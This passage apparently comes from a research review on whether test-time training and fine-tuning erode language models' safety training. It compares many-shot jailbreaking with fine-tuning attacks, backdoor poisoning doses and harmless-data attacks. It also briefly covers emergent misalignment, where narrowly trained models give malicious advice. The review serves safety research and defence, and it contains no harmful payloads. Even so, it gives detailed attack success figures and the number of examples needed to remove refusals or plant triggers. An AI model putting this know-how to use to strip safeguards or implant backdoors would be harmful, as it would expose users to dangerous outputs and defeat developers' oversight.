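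They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger and refuse other harmful requests. Raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. But all of these experiments test backdoors, and a general loss of refusals may not depend only on the number of harmful examples.

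An experiment by Qi and colleagues suggests that it fails when the other data contains refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful examples and added different numbers of safety examples, in which the assistant refuses a harmful request:

| Safety examples added | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 50 | 26.4% |
| 100 | 23.0% |

They then added trigger words to the 100 harmful requests and trained on these together with 100 refusals. The harmfulness rate was 63.3% for requests with the trigger and 4.2% for requests without it. The trigger allowed the model to learn both behaviors. Without it, the refusals and harmful answers trained the model to respond to the same kind of request in opposite ways. Book passages and ordinary questions don't conflict with the harmful examples like this, which may be why adding more of them offers so little protection.

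Refusals also seem to be more effective in training than in a prompt. Anil and colleagues placed 20 refusals ahead of 205 harmful examples in a prompt, and they made little difference. Mixing refusals into training data at the same ratio of about one to ten reduced the compliance rate from 92% to 72%. These results come from different models and tests, but a provider of test-time training could mix its own refusals into every update. This would be a partial defence, because GPT-3.5 still complied 23% of the time when trained on as many refusals as harmful examples.

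### Is there a power law?

For ordinary tasks, fine-tuning follows a law of the same form as many-shot jailbreaking. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models with 1 to 16 billion weights on translation and summarisation, and found that the loss on new texts fits

$$\text{loss} = A\,D^{-b} + E$$

where $D$ is the number of training examples, and $A$, $b$ and $E$ play the roles of the intercept, the exponent and the floor. Adding model size $X$ to the law gives $A\,X^{-a}D^{-b} + E$. In this version, a larger model has a lower intercept but the same exponent. Larger Claude 2.0 models, by contrast, had larger exponents when they read harmful examples in a prompt.

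Zhang and colleagues also found that the exponent was often much larger when they updated all the weights than when they used LoRA. Adding examples therefore helped more with full fine-tuning, and an exponent measured with one method would not carry over to the other.

Their smallest dataset had 8,000 examples, 800 times as many as the ten that broke GPT-3.5's safety training. They also chose the best checkpoint from each training run, so their curve describes what a model can learn from $D$ examples when training stops at the right time. An attack that takes a few training steps on a few examples is far outside the range of this law.

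*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that accuracy also follows a power law, rising in proportion to a power of the number of fine-tuning examples. The fit was more regular for tasks such as maths and coding than for following instructions, which is closer to complying with a harmful request. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the power law must stop holding at some point.

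The only published fit of harmful compliance to the number of training examples seems to be in an appendix by Souly and colleagues. For their backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, with $m$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $N$, they give

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\,N^{-0.86^{m}}$$

Taking the logarithm makes it easier to compare with the many-shot law:

$$-\ln(\text{ASR}) = \ln(N) \times 0.86^{m} + 0.15$$

The 0.15 is a floor, like $K$, and $\ln(N)$ takes the place of the intercept $C$. But $0.86^m$ decays exponentially in $m$ rather than as a power of $m$. Each extra example removes 14% of the remaining distance to the floor, so the distance halves every 4.6 examples, however many came before. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, each halving would require quadrupling the number of examples.

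The formula gives these success rates when the trigger is present:

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 examples in total | 100,000 examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% |

With 40 poisoned examples, the amount of harmless data makes almost no difference. With 10 or 20, a hundredfold increase in total data lowers the attack success rate by about 12 percentage points. The claim that only the number of poisoned examples matters is therefore weakest when that number is small, which is the case most relevant to test-time training.

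The formula is a rough description. A program searched for the simplest expression that matched the data, and Souly and colleagues warn that a different set of permitted operations or slightly different data could have produced another one. Rounding also affects the predictions. For a harmless backdoor that made GPT-3.5 switch to German, the printed formula, $(2/N)^{0.9^m}$, predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but in the experiments it took between 50 and 90. Replacing 0.9 with 0.94, which rounds to 0.9, raises the prediction to between 54 and 63.

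Even a good exponential fit at these doses would not rule out a power law at higher ones. In the toy model that takes one gradient step per example, the loss falls by roughly a third with each of the first five steps, while the probability of compliance rises from 5% to 66%. The loss then falls more slowly, approaching a power law. An experiment that records only success rates would mostly capture the early, roughly exponential stage, because 98% and 99% look nearly the same. Detecting the later stage would require measuring the loss on a compliant opening. Nobody seems to have fitted any curve to a general decline in refusals.

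### Does a larger model need a smaller dose?

Bowen and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that larger ones usually learned harmful behaviour faster. After five passes through the training data, the harmfulness score rose by 0.063 for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size. If this is the natural logarithm, a model with ten times as many weights would gain about 0.15 more on the 0-to-1 scale. The result was statistically significant for the loss of refusals (p = 0.001) but not for the code backdoor (p = 0.13).

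Google's Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend, with larger versions less vulnerable. The smallest Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the larger ones may not be unusually robust. When the researchers excluded this series, the trend for the backdoor was also significant from the second pass onwards. But they chose to exclude it after seeing the results, which makes this analysis less convincing.

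They also checked whether the effect of model size depends on the amount of harmful training. After one pass over the data, the effect of size on refusals was smaller (0.037), and it weakened as the share of harmful examples fell. From the second pass on, it no longer clearly depended on that share. They call this analysis exploratory. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is therefore weakest after the least training, and a few test-time steps are much less training than one pass over 5,000 examples.

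Other poisoning studies give mixed results on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples taught models to misjudge the sentiment of texts, and a model with 3 billion weights made over twice as many errors as one with 770 million. According to Bowen and colleagues, another attack from the same paper, meant to make models useless on other tasks, had less effect on the largest model.

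Souly and colleagues argue that model size may matter even though the number of poisoned documents is constant at 250. The larger models also read more clean text, and if that text weakens the poison even slightly, they must learn more from each poisoned document to end up equally compromised.

For refusals, the trend Bowen and colleagues found matches the many-shot result in the Claude 2.0 family but not the test-time results of Antonelli and colleagues, who tuned their settings on the smaller models. Bowen's team used the same learning rate for every model, which is a similar weakness. A fair test would require tuning the training for each model on a harmless task, then adding the harmful examples.

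### What ten examples means

A shot is a fairly clear unit of data, because the model reads it once and its effect depends on its wording and position. The effect of a training example also depends on the learning rate, how often the example is repeated, and what else is in the batch (the examples used in one training step).

Souly and colleagues measured the effect of learning rate with their German backdoor. At the highest rate they tried, 20 poisoned examples were enough for 80% success. At a rate 16 times lower, the attack needed 90 examples to reach the same success rate. Multiplying the number of examples by the learning rate doesn't give a usable measure of dose either, because that product was 3.6 times as large at the higher rate.

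The other examples in a batch can dilute the effect of a compliant one. If the toy model averages the gradient of one compliant example with those of 31 examples that have no effect on its weight, the step raises the probability of compliance from 4.7% to 4.9%, instead of to 11.4% without the dilution. Real training usually rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients, which offsets some of this dilution, so dividing by the batch size alone doesn't give the dose.

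Souly and colleagues also found that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. They tentatively suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, however many poisoned examples each step contains. That would fit the test-time training results, where extra steps often mattered more than extra examples.

The effect of harmful data also depends on when it appears in training. In their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, 20 poisoned examples could implant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, although 100 at the end worked well. The more harmless training came first, the more poisoned examples a late attack needed. They have no good explanation for this. If it holds for test-time training, and a service keeps its updates from one request to the next, the number of harmful examples needed to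 cause harm would depend on what the model had trained on before.

For each setting, the table gives the closest available measurement of the effect of ten harmful examples. The last two rows include only behaviour in response to a trigger.

| Setting | How the model receives ten examples | Gradient steps involving them | Result at the nearest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot prompt | Reads them once, all together | 0 | Claude 2.0 complied with 0% to 6% of requests at 16 shots |
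| Test-time training | Trains on all of them at every step | 1 to 10 | With five examples and five steps, 72% of replies were harmful, averaged over seven models |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples only | Sees them five times, with nothing else | 5 (Llama 2) | 50% of replies for Llama 2 and 89% for GPT-3.5 |
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 mostly harmless examples | Sees them five times, scattered among book passages | About 50 of more than 6,000 | No test used fewer than 25 harmful examples, apart from the control with none |
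| Fine-tuning with a backdoor | Sees them once, scattered among other examples | At most 10 | The fitted formula gives 19% in a dataset of 1,000 and 7% in one of 100,000 |
| Training from scratch with a backdoor | Sees them once, among billions of words | At most 10 | Even 100 documents failed |

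## Does the damage spread beyond what the examples contain?

An attacker usually wants an answer that the examples do not contain, since someone looking for weapons instructions has none to put in the prompt. The attack is therefore more dangerous if examples on one topic also unlock harmful answers on others. In the published tests, examples from a single topic did not unlock other topics when placed in a prompt, but a few training steps on a single topic unlocked nearly all the others.

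### From one topic to another

In most of their experiments, Anil and colleagues drew the examples and the final request from the same pool of questions, so the power law mainly describes that case. When they changed only the examples, examples of discrimination alone failed to get the model to comply with deceptive requests, but a mix of every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

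In their appendix, the researchers repeated the test for all four categories of malicious request, using mixed examples that left out the category of the final request. On most categories the attack was weaker than with matching examples, although it kept improving as they added shots. They plotted success rates, not the loss, so we can't tell whether the mismatch raises the intercept, which would only delay the attack, or lowers the exponent, which would weaken it at any length.

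The evidence that narrow examples fail comes from a single pair of topics, discrimination and deception. The two also seem to call for different kinds of answer. In the sample questions the researchers print, the discrimination question asks the assistant to argue for a prejudice, and the deception question asks how to run a disinformation campaign. Perhaps the discrimination examples failed because they never showed the assistant giving instructions, and examples from a different narrow topic would have worked better.

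For test-time training, Antonelli and colleagues sorted their 50 harmful requests into five categories: crime, cyberattacks, harassment, misinformation and violence. They trained four models on five examples from one category, then tested them on every category. ASR@10 averaged over the models was above 85% for almost every combination of training and test category. Training on misinformation examples worked least well, which they attribute to models refusing such requests less firmly in the first place. When the five examples came from the whole set, the same models averaged 99%, so limiting the examples to one category weakened the effect a little at most.

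The two experiments differ in several ways apart from reading and training:

| | Many-shot prompt | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 2.0 | Four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights |
| Examples | Up to more than 100 | 5, with five steps on all the weights |
| Example replies | Full harmful answers | Only the compliant opening |
| Narrow sources tested | 1 | 5 |
| Measure | Share of single responses | ASR@10 |

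The measure alone could explain part of the gap. If every request carried the same risk, a 17% chance of a harmful reply per try would be enough for an ASR@10 of 85%. At 64 shots, Claude 2.0 complied with 37% of deceptive requests, which could correspond to an ASR@10 of up to 99%. Even a 2% rate, which would look like failure on a plot of single responses, could give an ASR@10 of 18%. The narrow prompts might have failed less clearly if each request had been tried ten times.

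The example replies probably matter more. In the training experiment, the compliant openings followed the same formula on every topic, so a model that learned the formula could use it on any topic. The full answers in the many-shot prompts are much more specific to their subjects. Some of the five categories also overlap. For example, breaking into a government database is both a crime and a cyberattack. Each category has about ten requests, so a single request moves a model's score in that category by roughly ten points.

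A fair comparison would put the same full answers into a prompt and into a training set, test every pairing of source and target topic, and score both methods with the same measure. Until someone runs it, the safest reading is that the damage from training on short compliant openings spreads across topics, which doesn't show that the damage from training on just any narrow text would.

### Facts spread less through training

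Outside safety research, the best controlled comparison of in-context learning and fine-tuning points in the opposite direction. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. In most tests, the model could infer more from the facts when they were in its prompt.

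In one test, the model learned about fictional celebrities from sentences that put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of" a film. It then had to match a description to one of four names. With the whole dataset in the prompt, it was nearly always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, though guessing would have scored 25%. The training data also described other celebrities with the name last, and the model kept choosing those names, whatever the description.

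The gap between fine-tuning and reading in context narrowed when the facts were related. The researchers took a real hierarchy of 110 kinds of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote short articles about it. Fine-tuning now produced some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from related facts. Reading the articles in context still worked better overall, but it had almost no advantage on the hardest questions, which were about kinds that the articles had barely mentioned.

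These results support the view that a model can generalise differently from the same text depending on whether it reads the text or trains on it. We therefore can't use a many-shot curve to predict how far the effects of an update will spread. But the results don't support the safety experiments' finding that the effects of training spread further than those of reading.

The two findings may be compatible, because a safety-trained model can already write harmful answers on many topics, and an update only has to make it start one. In the celebrity test, fine-tuning failed to teach the model facts it could use flexibly, but it did teach a habit of choosing certain names, which the model then applied to questions where those names were wrong. Starting every reply with "Sure, here is" could be a habit of the same kind.

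If that is right, how far the harm spreads depends on what the attacker is trying to add. Training would spread willingness to comply widely. But if the attacker adds dangerous facts that the model doesn't already know, the model could use them more easily from the prompt than after training on them. However, fine-tuning generalised much better, often better than putting the facts in the prompt, when Lampinen and colleagues first had a model infer what followed from the facts and added the inferences to the training data. A test-time training system that expanded a user's text in this way before training on it might also generalise further from harmful facts.

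This explanation is speculative. The experiments used one model, mostly nonsense words, and 200 to 1,000 training steps, and did not involve refusals. Long contexts also interfered with the model's answers, so for the largest datasets the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents.

### From complying to misbehaving

Transfer across topics still involves one kind of behaviour, complying with harmful requests. Researchers call a wider spread emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security holes, behaves badly in unrelated conversations. It might give malicious advice to someone who asked an innocent question. This would be worse for a service that keeps its updates, because it would also harm users who never asked for anything dangerous.

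None of the test-time training experiments would detect damage that spreads beyond what the examples contain. Antonelli and colleagues measured whether an updated model complied with harmful requests, but for harmless requests they measured only whether it refused. Their tests would therefore not detect a model that answered a harmless question with sabotaged advice.

The many-shot experiments come closer to testing this, because two of the three tasks, the insults and the personality questions, involve bad behaviour that nobody asked for. A prompt full of insults followed by the personality test would show whether bad examples of one kind produce bad behaviour of another. But Anil and colleagues report results for mismatched examples only within the malicious requests, where the examples and the final request came from different categories.

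The power law is also hard to apply to emergent misalignment. It gives the loss on a particular kind of harmful reply, which a researcher has to choose before fitting the curve, so it can't predict unexpected behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. To compare reading with training, a researcher would have to ask the model the same broad set of innocent questions after it reads the examples and after it trains on them.

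### Training on the request alone

Harm can also increase without any examples of compliance. When Antonelli and colleagues trained models on the request alone, average ASR@10 rose from 4% to 17% at each model's best step. The table gives the full results with LoRA.

| Model | No training | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 2% |
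| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Average | 4.0% | 12.9% | 9.7% | 7.4% | 5.7% |

Four of the smaller models account for nearly all of the average rise. On the three smaller Qwen models, the effect was largest after one step and mostly faded with more training. Gemma never exceeded its starting rate with LoRA, though it reached 18% after one step that updated all its weights. The test has only 50 requests, so each one changes a model's rate by two percentage points, and picking the step count with the highest rate out of four would make the average rise a little even if training did nothing. That could explain the change on Llama 3 70B, from two requests to four, but not the one on Qwen 2.5 7B, from one request to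 19.

The two largest models barely changed on this set, and Antonelli and colleagues call them resilient, though they note that better-tuned settings might change this. They found a partial exception on a harder set of 48 requests about weapons, explosives and illegal drugs, where Qwen 3 32B went from 10% with no training to 25% after five steps. The average over all seven models rose from 30% to 52%, again at each model's best step. The 30% starting average comes mostly from two small Qwen 2.5 models that rarely refused these requests. The judge checks whether a reply is specific and addresses the request, not whether it is correct, so a high score from a very small model is weak evidence of real danger.

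The effect on this set is erratic. Qwen 3 8B complied with 9 of the 48 requests before training and 41 after one step. After five steps it complied with none, but it may have been producing broken replies by then, which the researchers count as safe. On the commercial fine-tuning service, training on the request alone produced no harmful replies from either model they tried.

The researchers conclude that test-time fine-tuning is enough to erode safety training. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the text the model trained on was harmful. A training step that makes a harmful request more probable might make the model more willing to continue that request in particular. Training the model on unrelated harmless text of the same length before sending the harmful request would separate the two explanations. Feng and colleagues ran a similar control in their simulated chat service,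 and most of the increase disappeared. So training on the wording of the request probably causes much of the damage, at least when the updates are this small.

### Training on harmless data

With more training, entirely harmless data can also weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023, in the same study that broke GPT-3.5's safety training with ten harmful examples. Xie, Song and Luo provided newer evidence in *Attack via Overfitting* (2025). They fine-tuned ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 8B, and tested them on the requests in AdvBench. Their judge counted a reply as a successful attack only if it was detailed enough to act on.

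| Training data | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Explicitly harmful examples | 97.3% |
| 10 harmless examples, in a procedure designed to weaken refusals | 94.8% |
| 50 examples with prohibited content but no explicit harm | 40.8% |
| 52,000 ordinary harmless examples | 38.7% |

The last row is the best guide to what happens when nobody intends any harm. The 52,000 examples are a public collection of ordinary questions and instructions with helpful answers. After training on them, every model complied with between 36% and 42% of the harmful requests. The table doesn't show how often the models complied before training, so we can't calculate the exact increase. But two of them, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, almost never complied when Qi and colleagues tested them before fine-tuning in 2023, using different requests and a different judge.

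Training on a dataset that large takes far more steps than a test-time update, which takes perhaps one to ten. The attack in the second row uses a more comparable number of examples, but its success depended on the designed procedure. When Xie and colleagues trained on the same ten examples in the ordinary way, attack success on Llama 2 was 4.4% instead of 92.6%. A few ordinary harmless examples therefore seem to do little damage. A provider should worry about harmless updates that accumulate over a long time, or about an attacker who chooses the harmless text carefully.

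An automated moderator gave the designed attack's training examples the lowest possible harm score, the same as ordinary data. The simplest way to use many-shot jailbreaking as a predictor, testing a text as a many-shot prompt before training on it, would presumably have cleared these examples too, since they contain no harmful answers to imitate. Xie and colleagues also found that the effect of the obedient-assistant examples from the 2023 study depended heavily on their order. Shuffling the same ten examples cut attack success on Llama 2 from 78% to 8% in the worst case. A moderator that reads examples one at a time would also miss this effect of order.

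### Harmless requests

If an update removes refusals in general, the model should also stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Antonelli and colleagues tested this with 100 harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones in JailbreakBench. They report that refusals consistently fell with more training steps, and conclude that the models became more compliant overall, not better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Their figures are less consistent than this suggests. The table gives the share of replies that their judge labelled as refusals after LoRA training on five examples.

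| Model | No training | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 13.1% | 14.4% | 9.9% | 11.7% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0% | 37.0% | 7.6% | 57.8% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.6% | 12.9% | 9.9% | 8.1% | 7.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 22.0% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.4% | 29.2% | 7.6% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.8% | 61.0% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
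| Qwen 3 32B | 10.1% | 10.8% | 15.3% | 16.0% | 14.9% |

Refusals fell sharply on some models, most clearly on the two smaller Qwen models that started above 10%. But the average refusal rate across all seven models rose from 15% to 26% after one training step. Qwen 3 32B refused more often than it did without training at every number of steps tested, and Llama 3 8B's refusal rate nearly doubled after five steps.

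Llama 3 8B probably hadn't become more cautious, since 62% of its replies to the benchmark's harmful requests were harmful after the same number of steps. More likely, the judge mistook broken replies for refusals. It was a small model that judged only whether a reply refused to help, and a reply that just repeats the request doesn't help. The researchers describe filtering out broken replies when they measure attack success, but not when they measure refusals. The table is therefore weak evidence about caution, though it does show that training on five harmful examples also changes how a model responds to harmless questions.

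### Why a law of harmful shots leaves this out

The many-shot power law has one variable, the number of harmful examples. The bounded version of the law, which works at zero shots, gives a constant there for each model, $C + K$. Neither a bare request nor a set of 52,000 ordinary questions with helpful answers contains any harmful examples, so the law predicts that training on either leaves the loss unchanged. But Qwen 2.5 7B's ASR@10 rose from 2% to 38% after one step of training on the bare request.

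A similar problem arises when harmless text in a prompt makes a model more compliant, as in the dispute over length and content. The weights stay the same in that case, so a researcher could in principle add prompt length as a second variable and fit a better curve from prompt experiments alone. Training changes the weights, so the curve's constants may change too.

The law could be repaired by letting $C$ depend on the training, so that a harmless update lowers the starting difficulty without changing the exponent, whereas safety training raised it. In the invented example with $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, an attacker needs 256 shots to reduce the loss to 0.5. If harmless updates lowered $C$ to 6, the attacker would need only 144. Some prompts that used to be too short would then work, even though the updates added no shots and might have produced no harmful replies of their own.

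Nobody seems to have tested this. A researcher could do so by measuring a model's many-shot curve before and after a few steps of training on harmless text. If only $C$ moved, and by a similar amount for similar training, the original curve would still be useful for estimating the harm after an update. But researchers would need training experiments to measure the size of the shift, since prompt attacks on the original model could not reveal it.

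## Does the outcome depend on how the model updates its weights?

In the experiments so far, the model took ordinary fine-tuning steps on a small set of supplied texts before answering. Other kinds of test-time training use different text or aim for a different result, which can change the harm or even reverse it. Some models update their weights continuously as they read a long prompt. This is the closest match to a many-shot attack, but nobody seems to have tested the safety of this method. Others train by reinforcement learning on their own answers, and when researchers mixed harmful requests into the training data, most of the models became less likely to comply.

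### How a model can train while it reads

Full attention, the usual form, compares each new token with all earlier ones, so the computation per token grows with the prompt. Tandon and colleagues limit attention to a sliding window of about the last 8,000 tokens. This keeps the computation per token constant, but the model can no longer attend to anything older than the window.

The model trains on the prompt as it reads, to retain some of the text it can no longer attend to. After each batch of about 1,000 tokens, it takes one gradient step to make those tokens more probable, then reads the next batch with the new weights.

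A 128,000-token prompt causes about 128 gradient steps, which change only the feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network. In a 24-layer model, updating six layers was enough for the model to benefit from long contexts as much as one with full attention does. Updating one or three was not enough, and updating twelve was hardly better than six. Each updated feedforward layer has a second one beside it that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned before deployment.

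Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model to update its weights at test time, because it looks for weights that work well when they stay fixed. Tandon and colleagues instead treat every training text like a user's prompt. The model takes gradient steps along the text, and an outer training process adjusts the starting weights to lower the loss over the whole text, measured as the weights change. Making that adjustment requires calculating how the result of each gradient step depends on the weights before it.

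This preparation matters a great deal. One test used a tiny transformer without attention, which had to predict each token from the previous one alone. Gradient steps from ordinary starting weights helped only slightly, but steps from prepared weights brought the loss close to that of a model with full attention.

Once a token has left the window, the model can't attend to it. The token then affects the model only through the weights, where its effect is combined with those of other tokens. The model also trains on its own output, taking another gradient step whenever that output fills a batch.

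### Loss, speed and recall at 128,000 tokens

Tandon and colleagues compared this model with a full-attention model of the same size, 3 billion weights, on text from books. The updating model had a slightly lower loss. In a smaller pair of models with 8,000 tokens of context, the loss was 2.805 for the updating model and 2.827 for full attention, which means the updating model gave the average next token about 2% more probability. The important result is that the 3-billion-weight updating model kept the same advantage as the context grew to 128,000 tokens, while the sliding window on its own and several other designs that use less compute than full attention got worse beyond 32,000 tokens.

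It also read a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times as fast. But it was much worse at recalling exact text. In these tests, the researchers hid a string in a long passage and asked the model to find it:

| Hidden string, 128,000 tokens | Full attention | Sliding window only | Sliding window with weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-key | 99% | 7% | 6% |
| Number | 86% | 5% | 5% |
| Random identifier | 64% | 5% | 3% |

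The window covers about 6% of the text, so the updating model found the pass-key roughly as often as the pass-key would fall inside the window by chance. The same is true at shorter lengths. With 16,000 tokens, half of which fit in the window, the model succeeded 46% of the time. The weight updates seem to have preserved almost none of the exact strings.

### What this implies for a many-shot prompt

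The models in this study had no safety training, so they had no refusals for an attack to remove. Nobody seems to have published a safety test of this design, the earlier test-time training layers it builds on, or Titans, a related design from Google. The conclusions below are therefore inferences from the loss and recall results.

The longest prompts in Anil and colleagues' study had nearly 70,000 tokens. If these held 256 harmful examples, each took up about 270 tokens, and a window of 8,000 tokens would hold about 30 of them. The rest could influence the reply only through the weights. The model would take about 70 gradient steps while reading, each on roughly four examples.

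If the updates preserved nothing useful, a 256-shot attack would work only as well as a 30-shot attack, and the power law would stop at the edge of the window. Claude 2.0 complied with 4% to 18% of requests at 32 shots and 39% to 73% at 205 shots, depending on the category.

The counting model from earlier, in which the attack works by copying the assistant's previous replies, gives a similar result. The probability of compliance is 61% with 30 visible examples and 93% with 256. An attack that relies on looking up earlier text would therefore be weaker when fewer examples are visible.

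But the recall tests may exaggerate how much the model would lose. They ask for a random string that appears once, which is the kind of detail that compression discards. A many-shot prompt repeats one pattern hundreds of times, and compression should keep that pattern. The model might forget the fortieth harmful answer and still learn that the assistant always complies. This could also make the test results easier to interpret, because the model would be less able to copy its answer from a distant example.

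The loss results also suggest the attack could carry over to test-time training. The training loss covers the whole prompt, including the compliant replies, so each gradient step resembles the supervised updates that jailbroke most models within five steps. The model would also train on the examples while still having the most recent ones in its context, a combination the fine-tuning experiments did not test.

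On the other hand, those experiments used settings chosen to break refusals, while these updates change only some of the weights and use settings chosen for ordinary text. The loss measurements are also weak evidence of how much the model would learn from harmful examples. They average over all the tokens in books, where a longer context probably helps mainly with names, topics and style. Some of the advantage over full attention exists before the first gradient step, so it doesn't come from learning from the context. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights predict the beginning of a text better because they don't also have to work for the rest of it. The advantage is smallest near the end of the context, where a many-shot prompt puts the harmful request.

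Harm could be worse if the model also trains on its own output. While writing a harmful reply of several thousand tokens, the model would already be training on the earlier parts of it. A refusal is usually much shorter than a batch, so it would have less influence unless the conversation contained many refusals.

The outer training process might also provide a defence. During safety training, a developer could let the model take gradient steps on long harmful prompts, then adjust the starting weights so that it still refuses after those steps. Ordinary safety training doesn't train for refusal after an update. This defence might fail in the same way as when Anil and colleagues trained a model against short many-shot prompts, which raised the intercept but hardly changed the exponent.

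A fairly simple first experiment would be to safety-train a model of this kind and test it on many-shot prompts of different lengths, running each prompt with the updates switched on and off. If the attack success rates diverged after about 30 shots, the gap would show how much of the attack's success depended on the weight updates.

### Storing the pattern directly in the weights

Tandon and colleagues compute a single loss at the end of the network. Other designs give each updated layer its own target, and the choice of target affects how a harmful prompt would change the weights.

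In-Place Test-Time Training comes from Feng and colleagues at ByteDance, a different group from the one that simulated a chat service. It updates the last matrix of the feedforward layers in an existing model, so a developer can add it with some further training instead of starting again. The model reads a chunk of text, then adds this to the matrix $W$:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} + \eta \sum_t v_t\, z_t^{T}$$

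Here $z_t$ is the layer's internal activation at token $t$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the target $v_t$ contains information about the token that came next. If a similar activation occurs later, the matrix makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed the earlier one. Feng and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, one update raises the score of the correct next token by at least a fixed amount and barely changes the scores of other tokens.

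This is the same kind of copying that an induction head does, but it is stored in the weights. Weight updates therefore don't always weaken copying. In a many-shot prompt, the start of each assistant turn is a cue that is always followed by a compliant opening. This kind of update seems well suited to learning that link.

The model might also learn the harmful behavior faster than a power law would suggest. The update formula adds the same amount for each repetition, whether or not the model already predicts the next token correctly, whereas ordinary gradient steps on the negative log-likelihood get smaller as the prediction improves. If each harmful example adds 0.1 to the toy model's weight, which starts at −3, the model complies 50% of the time after 30 examples and 95% after 60. From then on, every ten further examples cut the loss by about 63%, which is exponential decay. Real models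 rescale signals between layers, which would probably limit the effect, so the toy calculation only shows that the shape of the curve can depend on the update rule.

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) updates the same kind of matrix but uses a different target, the layer's own representation of the next position. That representation reflects the context as well as the next token, so the update might store something closer to "the assistant is complying" than to a particular opening word. This could generalize more easily to new requests.

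Earlier test-time training layers learn to predict a value from a key computed from the same token, so they learn to reconstruct the text rather than predict what follows. Under the same simplifying assumptions, Feng and colleagues show that training on a reconstruction target hardly changes the score of the correct next token, so these layers may be worse at storing the link between a cue and a compliant reply. In the 128,000-token tests, these layers also recalled exact strings as poorly as the other low-compute designs, with scores of 1% to 5%.

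*Titans* (2025) belongs to the same family. It combines attention over a limited window with a long-term memory that stores the context in its own weights as the model reads. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, describes the memory as updating continuously through a rule driven by surprise.

The memory stores a reply more strongly when the reply is more surprising relative to the memory's internal predictions, which may not match how improbable the model finds it. If surprise and improbability do go together, the memory might store compliant replies to harmful requests especially strongly, because a safety-trained model finds them improbable. The first few harmful examples would then change the memory most, and later ones would add less and less.

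In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the model picks out the passages of a long text that are relevant to the question and trains only on those. If the question is harmful, the most relevant passages in a many-shot prompt are the harmful examples on the same subject. Selecting them would discard any harmless filler, so harmful examples would make up more of the training text. A safety-trained model might instead decline to select them, which would keep them out of training.

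### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

With all these methods, the model trains on text the attacker wrote. Test-time reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, so the attacker has less control over the result. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when harmful requests get into this process.

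They used the majority vote from *TTRL*, which rewards answers that match the most common one without checking whether it is right. To count the votes, a program extracts a short label from each answer, such as the final number in a maths problem.

The toy model shows how this differs from supervised training. It starts out complying 4.7% of the time, so refusals win the vote on a harmful request. One step at a learning rate of 1 lowers compliance to 4.5%, whereas a supervised step on a compliant reply would have raised it to 11.4%. If the model had started out complying 60% of the time, compliance would have won the vote, and the same procedure would have raised it to 66%.

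Khattar and colleagues trained five small models on a stream of maths competition problems. They then added 60% as many harmful prompts, drawn from one of three jailbreak collections. One collection had been optimised to break Llama 3 8B. After 250 training steps, they measured the attack success rate on held-out prompts from the same collection.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks optimised for Llama 3 8B |
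|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Attack success fell in 13 of the 15 tests, stayed the same in one and rose in one. This is the main evidence that training on harmful requests can strengthen refusals. Antonelli and colleagues cite the study as evidence that injected prompts amplify harmful behaviour, but this happened in only one test in this table.

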